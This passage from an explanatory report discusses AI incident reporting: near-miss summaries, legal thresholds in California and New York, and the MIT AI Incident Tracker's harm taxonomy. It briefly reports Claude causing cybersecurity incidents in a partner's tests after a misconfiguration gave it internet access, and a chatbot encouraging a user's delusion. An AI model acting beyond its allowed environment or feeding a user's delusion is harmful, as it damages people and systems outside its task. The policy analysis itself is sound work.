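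Anthropic's four cybersecurity incidents all happened in tests built by the same partner. The partner had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it. Together, the four incidents point to a problem with how the partner set up its tests, whereas one alone might have looked like bad luck. Other developers using the same partner would have had good reason to want that information early, even if their own models had done no damage.

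On balance, the 2026 events support collecting near-misses, but under different rules from deaths. A law could keep strict deadlines for a short list of severe incidents and have companies report everything else in a periodic summary. California already requires large developers to send its emergency office a summary of certain risk assessments, normally every three months, so a similar summary of near-misses would not need an entirely new process. Companies could group repeated behaviour, so that the 20 visa applications would be one entry with a count of 20 and a full description. Legal protection for what companies report would probably make them more candid, though it should not shield a negligent company.

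Nobody has tested such an arrangement for AI agents. Opening a channel may not be enough, since staff in England's hospitals rarely report risks that have not yet caused an incident, even though they can.

### Harms added to the MIT AI Incident Tracker

Public databases can change their categories faster than legislatures can. The MIT AI Incident Tracker's *Harm Taxonomy* describes how a language model rates every incident in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about AI failures. The model assigns a severity level, from negligible to catastrophic, for each of 13 types of harm. Ten came from an earlier taxonomy by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. The tracker's developers added psychological harm, epistemic harm (damage to people's knowledge or ability to reason) and child sexual exploitation and abuse.

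Suppose a chatbot encourages a user's delusion, and the user becomes terrified of their family but suffers no physical injury or financial loss. If incidents were rated only for physical harm and lost money, this one would look negligible. A rating for psychological harm records what happened, and because an incident can have several ratings, adding this category does not remove incidents from the existing ones.

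The tracker's developers, like the airline with its saved conversations, can have the model rate old incidents for the new harms. But the model can only use what the original reports contain. A journalist who wrote about a chatbot's bad financial advice may never have asked how it affected the customer's mental health. The reports are voluntary and vary in quality, and the developers advise treating trends in the data as indicative. They say the model agrees with an expert consensus about as well as two experts agree with each other, so some ratings will be wrong.

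Adding a fourteenth type of harm would not close every gap. The scale's developers state that it cannot capture diffuse harms that build up over many events, such as job displacement. If 1,000 companies each replace 12 workers with an AI system, 12,000 people lose their jobs, but each incident would probably get a low rating, if anyone reported it. The study of 499 incidents includes the case of AI-written stories overwhelming magazine editors, but that harm was visible only because it severely affected a few publications.

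California's and New York's laws have the same limit, because they define a catastrophic risk as one involving more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. An AI system that gave slightly wrong medical advice to millions of people might contribute to far more than 50 deaths without any one conversation reaching that threshold. To find such a harm, researchers would have to compare death rates among people who did and did not use the system, and they can't make that comparison from an incident report.
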